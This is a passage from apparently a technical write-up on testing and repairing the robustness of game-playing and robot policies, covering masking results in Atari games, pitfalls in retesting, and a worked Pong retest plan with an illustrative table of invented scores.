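Binary masks almost completely removed the effect of new colours and shapes, as expected, since the policy no longer receives either. Performance with planes collapsed when Amidar's enemies became pigs, perhaps because the pigs were assigned to the wrong category. The masks even helped in Pong's lazy-enemy variant, which changes the opponent's behaviour but not its appearance.

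In Riverraid, the masks deleted the river banks. Agents trained with the masks still scored well on the usual river, probably because they had memorised its course, but lost about two thirds of their score when the river was made straight. The policy trained on ordinary frames lost only 15 percent. Masking therefore made the policy more fragile to changes in the river's course, which a test with recoloured objects would not reveal.

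The study did not test blur, compression or rotation, which could cause the detector to miss the ball or misplace a box. A tester must apply the change before the detector runs. If the detector reads object positions from the emulator's memory, blurring the frame cannot affect the masks, so a perfect score would not show that the policy can handle blur.

### How a retest can mislead

The most common mistake is to retrain a policy on the changes that made it fail and then run the same test again. A higher score shows that the training worked on those changes, but the policy may fail just as badly on others.

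The tester should leave whole families of change out of training, because changing only the strength doesn't make the test independent. A policy trained on rotations of up to 2 degrees may handle 3 degrees and still fail when the screen shifts by one pixel. Rotation, shift and perspective belong in one family because they all move objects. Blur and compression both remove fine detail, so training on blur also partly prepares a policy for compression.

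Choosing between versions of a repair can also leak information. If a developer tries ten training configurations and keeps the one that does best under rotation, rotation is no longer a held-out change, even if no rotated frame appeared in training. The same applies to a cleaner whose settings are tuned for each change.

A repair that lowers a policy's clean score can look better than it is if its loss is measured from that lower score. With CRT, SmolVLA succeeded in 32.2 percent of attempts under heavy lines, a loss of 31 percent from its new clean score of 47 percent, but 44 percent from its original 58 percent. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues report the larger loss. Measuring from the original clean score avoids the problem because it counts any damage to normal performance as part of the loss.

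Some scores also need a baseline for comparison. Sun and Zheng found that a Freeway agent that always moves forward scores about 21. A repaired policy that scores 21 on blurred frames may therefore have learned to ignore the screen.

Finally, the tester has to repeat the worst-case attacks on the complete system. A cleaner may remove an attack computed from the policy alone, but one computed through the cleaner and the policy together might succeed. If the cleaner uses random noise, each attack needs several runs, because the gradient from a single run may be misleading.

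### A worked retest plan

Suppose a Pong policy loses nearly every point on brightened and on rotated frames, and the developer wants to repair it by augmentation. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Train ten standard networks and record their clean scores and severity sweeps.
2. Continue training a copy of each network with random brightness offsets of up to 20 grey levels in either direction. Give a second copy the same amount of extra training on ordinary frames.
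3. Use brightness alone to choose the training settings. Keep rotation, shift and perspective out of both training and selection.
4. Write down what counts as success, such as a clean score within 1 point of the original and a gain of at least 10 points on each held-out change.
5. Freeze all the networks. Test them on clean frames, on brightness offsets inside and outside the training range, and on the held-out changes at several strengths.
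6. Run gradient attacks at one, three and five grey levels, computed separately for each network.
7. Repeat the experiment with the roles reversed, training on rotations and shifts and holding out brightness.

The invented averages below show how to read part of the result.

| Test | Original | Extra ordinary training | Brightness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frames | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 20 levels brighter | −15 | −14 | 18 |
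| 40 levels brighter | −21 | −21 | 6 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −19 | −18 |
| Gradient attack, one grey level | −21 | −21 | −21 |

After the repair, the average score over the two brightness tests and the rotation test rises from −18.7 to 2, but nearly all of the gain comes from brightness. Rotation improves by 2 points, and extra ordinary training accounts for half of that. The repair also lowers the score on clean frames by 2 points and gives no protection against the attack, so it fails both conditions set in step 4.

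If the developer now adds rotations to the training, rotation can no longer serve as the held-out test. Shift and perspective changes are too similar to rotation to replace it. The next retest needs a family of changes that the repair has not used, such as blur and compression, at strengths that leave the ball visible.
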